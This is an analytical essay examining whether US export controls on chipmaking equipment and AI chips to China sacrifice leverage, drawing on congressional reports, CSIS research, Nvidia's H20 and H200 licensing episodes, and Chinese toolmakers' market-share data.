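# The case that US chip export controls cost little leverage because China would replace American technology anyway

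## The fear of lost leverage and the reply to it

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Washington's stated purpose is to slow China's production of chips for weapons, surveillance and artificial intelligence. Some of the rules are extraterritorial, meaning they apply to goods that foreign companies make and ship entirely outside the United States, because American technology went into those goods.

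Critics worry that export controls erode American leverage, meaning the power to harm another country by withholding something it cannot soon get elsewhere. Each use of that power gives buyers and suppliers a reason to find alternatives. Supporters of tighter controls reply that China set out to replace American technology before the controls existed and will keep trying whatever Washington does, so the controls sacrifice little leverage.

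### The machines and the companies that make them

A chip begins as a disc of silicon, called a wafer, inside a fabrication plant, or fab. For each layer of the chip, machines lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, clean the surface and check it for faults. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates economic and security threats from China, says making a single chip takes over a hundred different pieces of equipment. Official texts call these machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME.

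Lithography is the step that prints a chip's patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns and sell for hundreds of millions of dollars each. China's advanced chips depend on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, some of which it can still buy.

Five toolmakers hold about 80 to 85% of the chipmaking equipment market. Three are American: Applied Materials, which sells most kinds of machine except lithography; Lam Research, which is strongest in etching, deposition and cleaning; and KLA, which makes inspection and measurement tools. ASML, in the Netherlands, has roughly 83% of the lithography market and is the only maker of EUV machines. The American companies sell nothing comparable to ASML's lithography machines. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, sells many of the same kinds of machine as Applied and Lam. If the US stops Lam from selling an etcher to a Chinese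 fab, Tokyo Electron may be able to sell one instead, which the industry calls backfilling.

Makers of chipmaking tools keep leverage over their customers after a sale, because fabs rely on them for spare parts, repairs and upgrades. A government that can stop this servicing can degrade machines that China already owns.

### How an American export control works

Most goods can leave the United States without a licence. An export control requires the seller to get one, which for chips comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sorts controls by what triggers them: the item, the customer, the purpose, or the help that an American gives. Controls on customers work mainly through the Entity List, the Commerce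 Department's list of organisations to which exports of controlled goods need a licence. Controls on help apply to Americans wherever they are. Since October 2022, an American engineer has needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if no American product is involved.

A licence requirement can still allow sales, depending on how the agency reviews applications. When it listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, the agency presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for the most advanced chips and judged other applications case by case. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates. The agency approved 110 and denied 22, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP; the others were still pending or had been returned without a decision.

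The main controls began in April 2018, when the Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from its American suppliers. It restored ZTE's access that July. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. In October 2022 Washington restricted the whole country's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, and it widened both sets of controls a year later. In December 2024 it added 140 companies to the Entity List and wrote two extraterritorial rules for chipmaking equipment.

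### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

Those two rules extend the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods because they or their parts were made with American technology, software or equipment. For about sixty years after its creation in 1959, the rule applied mostly to military goods and satellites. In 2020 Washington applied it to ordinary commerce with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company.

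The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) contains the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. A foreign exporter applies it roughly as follows.

1. Is the machine of a listed type? The rule covers specified tools for advanced chip production. If the machine is not among them, this rule does not apply.
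2. Does it have an American link? Any of three will do. The machine may be the direct product of listed American technology or software. It may come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Or it may contain something, such as a chip, that came out of a plant equipped in that way.
3. Is it going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and does the exporter know this or have reason to know it?
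4. Where does the exporter sit? A company shipping from any of 33 named countries, Japan and the Netherlands among them, needs no American licence, provided it has no parent company in China or another embargoed country. The same goes for exporters in any other country that has adopted equivalent controls of its own.

The rules reach foreign-made machines mainly through the chips inside them. The agency found American tools so common in chip fabs that it presumes any chip has passed through at least one, so, as CSIS puts it, "effectively all chips on earth are considered U.S. origin." A listed machine with even one chip in it therefore raises a "red flag" under the regulations, which the exporter has to resolve before shipping. Foreign goods with little American content normally fall outside US jurisdiction, but the agency set the minimum at zero for listed machines that contain an American-origin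 chip.

Suppose a Japanese company assembles a listed etching machine in Japan from Japanese parts, plus one control chip from a Taiwanese fab that uses Applied Materials equipment. That chip brings the whole machine under American jurisdiction. But the company needs no American licence, because the machine ships from Japan, one of the 33 exempt countries. Whether it can go to Shanghai depends on Japanese rules. A Korean company shipping the same machine from South Korea, which is not exempt, would need an American licence unless the South Korean government had adopted an equivalent control.

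So the 33 countries are exempt from the licence requirement but still subject to US jurisdiction, and Washington can end the exemption by editing a list of names. That list was still in the regulations in December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, interprets the exemptions as a way to put pressure on allies, who keep them by bringing their own controls into line. The companion rule works the same way for a wider range of equipment and parts, but only where the transaction involves a specially marked company on the Entity List. Rhodium counted sixteen such companies at the start, all close to Huawei's chip effort.

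### Two fears that people run together

Warnings about lost leverage usually mix two kinds of conduct, by different actors with different motives.

Chinese buyers may drop American technology. A fab that expects another ban might replace its Lam etchers with machines from Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, or Naura might replace the American components in its own machines. Switching to Chinese substitutes is indigenization, while de-Americanization also includes switching to Japanese or German ones. Either way, the United States has less to withhold in its next ban. Rhodium Group called it an "uncomfortable truth" that the controls had so far accelerated China's campaign to build its own supply chain, and noted that Chinese equipment suppliers had been cutting their exposure to American parts for years. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to adopt American restrictions, and ASML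 expects such a blockade to speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 that relays the trade publication Digitimes. ASML is not a neutral forecaster, since China accounts for about a fifth of its sales this year.

Foreign suppliers may take American technology out of their own products. The machine may work exactly as before and go to the same customer, but a Dutch, Japanese or Korean toolmaker that removes every American link can sell it without Washington's permission. The United States then loses control over sales of that machine to any country, and American component makers lose a customer that had no complaint about them. The exemption keeps this pressure low for ASML and Tokyo Electron at present, because they can make most of their Chinese sales without an American licence. Withdrawing it would give them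 a reason to redesign their machines.

Allied governments already object on grounds of sovereignty. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" and that the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, voiced serious concerns about it. People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute. Such resentment is a motive for designing out American technology, but it is not evidence that any engineer has started doing so.

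American chip firms object to losing revenue rather than leverage. Their trade association, SIA (2024), told the Commerce Department that China accounted for 35% of US chip sales in 2022 and that American firms need this revenue to stay ahead. Supporters of the controls reply that demand for chips will move elsewhere. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said that if China were shut out, the fabs "would be built somewhere else".

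### The reply in four premises

The Select Committee set out one of the fullest versions of the reply in a 2025 report. The work was bipartisan, with a Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, and a Democratic ranking member during the investigation, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois. Analysts at the American research organisations CSIS, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND have also defended versions of the case. It has four premises.

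1. The Chinese aim predates the controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP traces it to 2015 at the latest, when a Chinese state committee published a roadmap for making the machines at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security goes back further, writing that Chinese leaders have wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. This bears on Chinese buyers: the controls cannot have created an ambition that was already there.

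2. No American concession would end it. In the committee's words, the Communist Party and its companies will continue "regardless of any export restrictions or relaxations thereof". This also concerns Chinese buyers, and it carries more weight than the dates do. A policy can begin before a threat and still fade once the threat goes away, so an early start does not prove that China would have persisted.

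3. The obstacle is technical difficulty and not lack of will. China would already be making the equipment if it could, the committee argues, and its toolmakers may have as much state money as they can absorb, in which case more determination in Beijing buys little extra speed. This is the answer to the fear that controls hurry Chinese buyers along. The support for it is rather thin: the study that the committee cites on absorbing money dates from March 2021, a year and a half before the October 2022 controls.

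4. American technology is too embedded for allied firms to remove soon. Of the four, only this one addresses foreign suppliers. The committee puts it in legal form: "virtually any complex SME contains an integrated circuit", so jurisdiction follows. To escape, a Dutch or Japanese company would have to do more than find non-American parts. It would need chips from a fab with no American equipment in it. That describes the law and the fabs of today, and how long it stays true is a matter of engineering and money.

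"China would do it anyway" sums up the claims about Chinese aims and persistence, but it has no bearing on what foreign suppliers do. Whether ASML or Tokyo Electron redesigns a machine depends on what the redesign costs, how much Chinese business it would save and how likely Washington is to withdraw the exemption. Either company could decide for or against a redesign even if Beijing were wholly committed to self-sufficiency. If anything, a supplier that expected China to replace all foreign tools soon would have less reason to undertake an expensive redesign to keep selling there.

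Even for Chinese buyers, the claim that China would replace American technology anyway doesn't fully answer the critics, who mostly object that the controls make this happen sooner. If controls bring forward a working Chinese substitute by five years, the United States loses five years of leverage, even if China would eventually have built one anyway. Supporters can fairly answer that leverage China is bound to erode is worth using while it lasts. But supporters who argue this are weighing the delay the controls impose against the leverage they use up, which means accepting that the lost leverage matters.

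Some supporters of the controls reply that they add nothing to China's effort to replace American technology. Others accept that the controls add some urgency but judge that the delay they cause outweighs it. A report by the House Select Committee on the CCP contains both positions. It says that steep limits on sales will not affect Beijing's goals, but concedes that controls on only a few kinds of equipment open a market for Chinese toolmakers, who then get the customers and engineering feedback they need to improve. The committee proposes restricting nearly all advanced and mid-range equipment together, so that China has to replace every type of machine at once, with fewer fabs to practise in. The committee is therefore defending much broader controls than those in force, and it agrees with critics who say that the existing ones have helped Chinese toolmakers.

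## Chinese plans and conduct: would China do it anyway?

Beijing wrote down its wish to make its own chips and chip machines long before the ZTE ban of April 2018. A science and technology plan from 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and started state "mega projects" to get there. In September 2015 Chinese officials published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, a programme for moving the country into advanced industries. They wanted Chinese products to have largely replaced imports in key industries by 2025, and they set dated targets for chipmaking equipment. (Chip generations go by a figure in nanometres, or nm, and a smaller figure means a newer generation.)

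| Equipment | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for 90–32 nm chips | 50% Chinese-made | Before 2020 |
| Lithography machines for 90 nm chips | 50% Chinese-made | Before 2020 |
| Tools for 20–14 nm chips | 30% Chinese-made | Before 2025 |
| DUV immersion lithography machines | Production in China | Before 2025 |
| EUV lithography machines | Production in China | Before 2030 |

Gregory Allen, who directed an AI centre at CSIS, set out these targets in a November 2024 CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He offers them as proof that China aimed to replace American technology before the controls began. RAND funded the research, but the views are Allen's.

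China's chip ambitions predate the severe American controls, but they may still have been partly a response to American policy. The United States had kept its best chipmaking equipment from China for decades, a policy that a 2002 government review set out explicitly. China could buy only machines that were several years behind the state of the art. The planners of 2006 and 2015 were therefore already working under mild American restrictions, and the 2015 roadmap lists national security among the industry's driving forces.

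China's aim of replacing American technology is easier to date than its spending on that aim. Allen notes that Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the controls of October 2022. But that was also three years after the US acted against ZTE and just after it put SMIC on the Entity List, so the money could as easily have been a response to those measures. AMEC, another Chinese toolmaker, is a better example because it took an investment from the state chip fund in 2015, before either measure. Allen also concedes that the earlier plans had less money behind them. This matters because critics of the controls worry mostly about the spending, and a government can hold an aim for decades while spending little on it.

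The roadmap offers a rough check on whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking, because officials set its deadlines before the ZTE ban. If the controls had sped it up greatly, China should be ahead of schedule on equipment. Bernstein Research, an equity research firm that Allen cites, found in September 2024 that China would probably beat the roadmap's targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment. That is evidence against a large acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, since the targets may have been unrealistic and China might have missed them by more without the controls.

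### Allen's case that no concession would work

Defenders of equipment sales argue that revenue from China pays for American research, and that Chinese firms that can buy American machines have less reason to fund rivals. Allen replies that both arguments assume Chinese strategy depends mainly on what Washington does, and cites two industries where it evidently did not.

The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Naura, a Chinese company, makes machines for both solar cells and chips. Allen attributes the different results in solar and chips to the far greater complexity of chipmaking equipment.

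The other is electric cars. Tesla moved into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers such as the battery maker CATL. By November 2024, according to a Chinese state newspaper that Allen quotes, more than 95% of the parts in Tesla's Shanghai cars came from China. Those suppliers now serve Tesla's competitors too, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for them. In this case, foreign business trained a Chinese industry rather than holding it back.

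These cases seriously weaken the idea that selling to China keeps it dependent. They are weaker evidence that controls don't speed up China's efforts to replace foreign technology, because nobody can know how its solar industry would have developed under an export ban. Allen accepts this and warns against drawing firm conclusions about controls from such anecdotes. Shipping an etcher also transfers much less know-how than Tesla did by building a factory in Shanghai and teaching its suppliers. Foreign toolmakers did still transfer some know-how. Before October 2022 they trained Chinese fabs and helped them plan and troubleshoot advanced production, and Allen's industry sources said some did contract research for them.

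Allen then imagines the United States offering to sell China unlimited nuclear submarines. By the logic of the two arguments, this would be shrewd policy, since American shipyards would earn money and Chinese ones would lose orders. But Allen argues that China would buy the submarines, take them apart, pass the technology to its own shipyards and keep funding them, because it would never believe the offer was permanent.

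The argument depends heavily on that last step. With submarines, the disbelief arises because the two countries might fight each other. The reason for disbelief is less obvious with etching machines. Chinese fabs bought American tools for years and, as far as anyone can tell, expected to keep buying them. If they now treat every American supplier as temporary, the bans since 2018 are a large part of the reason. The comparison also treats China as a single buyer. Unlike a navy, which is an arm of the state, a fab has to sell chips at a profit, and it may prefer the better foreign machine until someone makes it choose otherwise.

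Allen concludes that no American policy could now persuade China to give up de-Americanization, and that Washington should make that effort as expensive and complicated as possible. He may well be right, but the critics still have a point, because a process can be irreversible today without having been inevitable in 2017. Allen comes close to granting this when he writes that there is "really no turning back" and that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy, including Chinese investment in substitutes. This is a good argument against relaxing the controls, but it doesn't show that imposing them had no drawbacks.

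### ZTE, YMTC and the fear of the next ban

The best evidence for the critics comes from the same paper. Allen says the ZTE ban unambiguously made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders and companies. In speeches at the time, Xi Jinping and other leaders treated the ban as a turning point that justified pursuing self-reliance. Pony Ma, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said in May 2018 that China's advanced mobile payments counted for little without Chinese chips and operating systems. Beijing changed its semiconductor policy over the following years and told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry.

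In 2019, when no significant American control applied to it, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most advanced chipmakers, began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people, including staff at YMTC's suppliers, worked on it full time, according to Nikkei Asia reporting that Allen cites. As part of the campaign, YMTC formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

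Both supporters and critics of the controls can cite YMTC. The company started replacing American technology before the controls targeted it, so supporters can argue that sparing other companies might not keep them as customers either. But it started a year after Washington cut ZTE off from its suppliers, so critics can argue that YMTC acted because it saw the same could happen to it.

The two readings are compatible because they answer different questions. The timing favours the critics on cause, since the 2006 and 2015 plans had been in place for years and only the risk of a ban changed just before 2019. The case favours supporters on remedy, because a company that acts on fear of future controls will not stop just because none apply to it now. It also means that a control affects companies well beyond those it names. A study comparing listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones would miss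 most of this effect, because the unlisted ones were reacting too.

Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese officials and companies want local equipment more, but denies that this amounts to faster indigenization, "which depends upon more than just desire." That distinction is fair, but the 800 people and new partnerships went beyond desire, because they gave Chinese toolmakers orders and a demanding customer to learn from.

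### AI chips as a test of intent

Allen's claim about concessions is hard to test on chipmaking equipment, where Washington has mostly tightened controls. AI chips allow a better test, because the United States banned exports of two Nvidia chips to China and later allowed them again. The comparison is imperfect, since chips are finished goods and not the machines that make them, but Beijing's response shows what it does when an American supplier becomes available again.

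Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that sales keep China dependent on American technology while bans force its companies to improve. He repeated the argument to Congress in December 2026, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report that notes Nvidia's financial interest in the question. He argues that engineers who build on Nvidia's chips and software keep buying them, and that every chip Nvidia sells takes a sale from Huawei. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the nation is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly argued in 2025 that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the revenue to compete elsewhere.

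The first chip was the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the US export limits of the time. The US government banned its sale there in April 2025 but reversed the ban that July. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work.

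The H200 is a stronger chip and so a more serious offer. Trump said in late 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the administration began reviewing licence applications case by case. It cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the list of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were still negligible.

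Beijing was rationing H200s. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers for training AI models, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, the everyday running of finished models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The Information first reported these details, which appear in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, and that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten companies had the full allowance, Washington was prepared to license about a million chips, at least five times the total Beijing might approve.

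By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, and several large internet companies had each received around 10,000. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that later that month Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, but had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. The company gave no reason. It made the announcement during the eleven days between Huang's resignation and his return, so the halt may have had as much to do with Washington as with Beijing.

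Supporters can fairly cite this as evidence that concessions don't end the campaign. Washington offered better chips than any Chinese company could make, and Beijing turned most of them away. Sacks himself told Bloomberg in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. Beijing's refusal also weakens Nvidia's argument, because American sales can take customers from Huawei only if Beijing lets them. Beijing reserved inference for Chinese chips, which are good enough for that work, and admitted Nvidia's for training, where Chinese chips fall short.

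Chinese companies behaved differently from their government. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Without pressure from the state to switch, these firms would evidently keep buying American chips, as Huang expects.

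The H200 case can't show whether Beijing would have applied that pressure without the earlier bans. By 2026 Chinese officials had seen Washington permit, forbid and again permit chip sales, with conditions each time. That record might have persuaded even a government that had never cared about self-reliance to pursue it. Beijing could also be holding out for better chips, in which case the stockpile in Hong Kong is partly a bargaining position. And it can be selective because Chinese AI chips now exist in useful numbers, which critics would attribute partly to the customers that American bans sent to Huawei.

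### What Moolenaar has asked for

John Moolenaar opposed both reopenings. In July 2025 he objected that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms could mass-produce, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reports that he told an audience that month that controls should stop China's military "from leapfrogging ahead with U.S. hardware."

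A month later, Moolenaar proposed a compromise that is in some tension with his committee's view that American sales do not change Beijing's goals. In a letter to the commerce secretary, he sought to balance limits on Chinese AI with "the desire to keep China dependent on U.S. hardware." His "rolling technical threshold" would let American companies sell China chips marginally better than the best that China was making at scale, so the permitted chips would improve as Chinese chips did. A second limit would hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, 2025).

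The scheme makes sense only if access to American chips affects how much Chinese buyers rely on them, which is Huang's premise. Moolenaar could answer that Beijing's aim is fixed but Chinese companies' purchases can change, and the black-market prices support this. But if purchases can change, sales policy does influence how quickly Chinese chipmakers win customers. The scheme also has a practical weakness. Beijing rationed the H200, which was well ahead of China's own chips, so it would presumably find it easier to refuse a chip that was only slightly ahead.

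By December 2025, Moolenaar was stressing Chinese weakness. In a letter to the commerce secretary about the H200 that month, released by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he wrote that DeepSeek had to train its models on smuggled Nvidia chips. According to the committee's *Moolenaar: U.S. Winning the AI Race Against Weak Chinese Chip Sector* (2025), the available evidence indicates that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. If so, that supports the committee's premise that China has the will to replace American technology but lacks the ability.

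He wrote about DeepSeek again in January 2026, this time about the help that comes with buying chips. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, he said extensive technical support from Nvidia had let DeepSeek get high performance out of chips that Washington had since restricted. Like Tesla's suppliers in Allen's example, DeepSeek learned from an American company. But its skill is in getting more out of Nvidia's chips, which may tie it more closely to Nvidia, while Tesla's suppliers learned to make car parts for anyone.

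Moolenaar's most recent statements concern espionage, smuggling and military use more than indigenization. He said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026) that American companies should never give Chinese companies their most advanced chips, and he wants export controls in the year-end defence bill. On 4 December 2026, he and Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, again urged Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year, in the Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

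Moolenaar says he wants a statute so that the controls continue from one administration to the next. If Allen is right about Beijing, making them permanent would sacrifice little leverage over Chinese planners, who already expect to lose access to American technology. Chinese companies seem less committed to replacing it, judging by their orders for Nvidia's weaker chips. A law that no president could waive would give them the same reason to switch away from American technology that YMTC had in 2019.

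## Sales, market share and patents: have controls sped China up?

Critics of the controls believe that Chinese firms are replacing American tools faster than they otherwise would have. Testing that claim means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese toolmakers hold 14% of their home market when the controls begin and 30% five years later. If their share would have reached 24% anyway, the controls account for only 6 of the 16 points gained.

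In the same invented example, the share would have risen from 14% to 24% in five years without controls, or 2 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 30% in eight years instead of five, so the controls would have shortened US leverage by three years.

Real market data can supply the 14% and the 30%, but nobody can observe the 24%, and most of the dispute is about how to estimate it.

### The Select Committee's investigation

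The most detailed sales figures are in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published on 7 October 2025. Over 11 months, the committee collected data from all five toolmakers for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and the first months of 2025. The companies had a chance to comment on the findings before publication. Outsiders can't check most of the data because the committee keeps the documents in its files.

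Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China provided 39% of the companies' combined revenue, up from about a quarter. At ASML, China's share of the machines sold roughly doubled:

| ASML lithography machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry (an older type) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
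| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

By revenue, China's share of ASML's 2024 sales was only 36%, because ASML's most expensive machines, the EUV ones, cannot go there.

The House Select Committee on the CCP treats these sales as proof of growing reliance on foreign tools. The sales may also reflect a temporary surge. Some toolmakers told the committee that they shipped China its backlog of orders from 2021 and 2022 because customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023. Gregory Allen argues in a 2024 paper for CSIS that Chinese fabs were mainly stockpiling before the next round of controls. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to absorb the tools they had already bought.

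ASML's orders fit Allen's explanation. The Dutch government restricted the company's three best immersion models in late 2023. Chinese orders for the next model down, which most fabs could still buy, nearly tripled the following year. By early 2025, China's share of ASML's revenue had fallen to 24%.

If fear of controls drove much of the buying, the $38 billion is weak evidence of how dependent China would have been without controls. The stockpile also reduces American leverage, because Washington can't withhold machines China already has, though it can still withhold parts and servicing.

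### Would less selling mean less indigenization?

The committee doesn't expect tighter limits to change Beijing's goals or speed up Chinese toolmakers, which may already have all the state money they can absorb. It estimates that China's main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds since 2014.

Newer evidence is mixed on whether China's chip equipment industry can absorb more capital. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) cites a Chinese industry association official who says dozens of Chinese companies now make the key equipment for every step of chipmaking, with no major differences between their products. Funding another near-identical etcher would bring little progress. But the insiders also say the controls sped up the industry's growth and drew in the extra companies. And the committee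 expects SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker close to Huawei, to use a recent $2.8 billion fundraising to expand across the whole equipment market, which suggests the industry still has uses for more capital.

The committee also argues that foreign sales speed up China's effort to replace foreign tools with its own. One Shenzhen state body owns SiCarrier and two fabs that are among the five toolmakers' top Chinese customers. The committee expects the fabs to use their foreign machines to help SiCarrier improve its own. This is a prediction, but a plausible one, since a toolmaker learns a lot from seeing a rival's machine at work.

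That is part of the committee's case for forcing China to replace every type of tool at once. Its proposed ban would also cover components, because toolmakers often buy half or more of their parts from outside vendors. It also wants to bar any fab in the world that uses American or allied tools from using Chinese ones, so that Chinese toolmakers have fewer customers to learn from. The committee predicts China's production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt."

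No ban that broad exists, so the prediction is untested, but a narrower case suggests the opposite. CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers, lost access to American tools in January 2025. It has since become "a key incubator for domestic equipment companies", according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay on the Chinese chip industry. The committee could answer that Chinese memory makers were still able to fill the gaps with Japanese tools, which its proposal would take away.

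The committee quotes remarks by two chief executives in late 2022 to show that the toolmakers could afford to lose China. ASML's Peter Wennink expected a "temporary hiccup" at worst and little change to the company's outlook for 2030. Rick Wallace of KLA said that customers who chose not to invest in China would invest elsewhere, so to KLA "it doesn't matter that much." Both men had an interest in reassuring investors, and their forecasts have not been tested, because their companies' Chinese sales soon boomed. The remarks are also about revenue and don't address whether the fabs that remain in China would switch to Chinese tools.

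### Allen's data on market share and research

Allen found that in 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of what customers in China bought. Bernstein Research put their share of the Chinese market at 15%. Almost all of this equipment was for older generations of chips. The committee puts the same share at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020. But the SMIC listing and the controls of October 2022 both fell within that period, so the rise alone doesn't show how much of the growth the controls caused and how much would have happened anyway.

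Allen also added up research and development (R&D) spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew extremely fast from 2015, and growth slowed somewhat after 2021. He reasons that if controls had caused a boom, growth should have been modest before them and rapid afterwards.

This is decent evidence against a dramatic effect, but a falling growth rate is a weak sign of a slowdown, because the rate falls even when a company adds the same sum to its research budget every year. Allen notes that the increases remained very large in absolute terms.

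He offers two explanations for the slower growth and says the data can't settle which is right. The first is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese officials and fabs more eager to use local tools, while leaving Chinese toolmakers free to buy American parts and advice. That eagerness was already near its maximum by the time of the 2022 and 2023 controls, so they added little to it, but they cut off much of the foreign help. On this account, the earlier controls sped China up, roughly as the critics say, and the later ones slowed it down. The second explanation is that fabs were stockpiling foreign machines and so had less need of Chinese ones for a while. If so, domestic sales should have picked up once the stockpiling stopped.

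The R&D data also have gaps. Naura earned about 18% of its revenue from battery and solar equipment, which its accounts don't separate out. More seriously, the data exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish figures. Huawei has faced some of the toughest American controls and has responded by investing across the Chinese chip industry, so any acceleration may well be largest where Allen had no data.

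### Chinese toolmakers' share since 2023

Chinese companies made roughly 35% of the chipmaking machines installed in the country's fabs in 2025, up from about 25% in 2024, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). This share isn't directly comparable with Allen's 9.6%, because the two figures measure different things. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a South Korean news report that draws on a Chinese research firm, gives both measures. Chinese tools made up 35% of installations but only about 23% of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment that year, probably because Chinese machines are cheaper.

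The fair comparison is therefore between 9.6 to 15% in 2023 and about 23% in 2025, which is still a fast rise. On the committee's figures, the home share grew by 8 points in the three years to 2023. It then grew by roughly 9 more in two years, although the numbers come from different sources and may not match exactly.

Some of that rise could be an after-effect of stockpiling. When fabs cut back on foreign machines, the Chinese share goes up even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more. A worldwide shortage of equipment has also pushed Chinese fabs towards local suppliers, as 이 notes, and that has little to do with US controls. But Chinese toolmakers are also selling more. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of the ten listed companies increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, though gross margins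 mostly failed to keep up.

Progress varies greatly by type of tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tracks Chinese companies' share of the world market and updated its figures in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026).

| Type of tool | Change in Chinese share of world market, 2019–2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing (CMP) | +8 points | 12.6% |
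| Etching and cleaning | +6 points | 10.2% |
| Deposition | +6 points | 9.8% |
| Lithography | Negligible | 0.2% |

China has advanced least in lithography, even though it has been unable to buy the best machines since 2019. If controls were the main cause of Chinese progress, lithography should have advanced most, so this supports Allen's view that technical difficulty matters more. Polishing fits the critics' argument better. The Chinese share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 controls. Almost all of the gain since 2019 went to one company, Hwatsing.

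CSET thinks the controls "almost certainly" increased demand for Chinese tools, but it can't measure by how much because its data have no comparison group. It also warns that market share lags behind innovation and omits tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself. Market share omits prototypes too, so the EUV machine that Chinese scientists have reportedly built would not change the lithography figure until one was sold.

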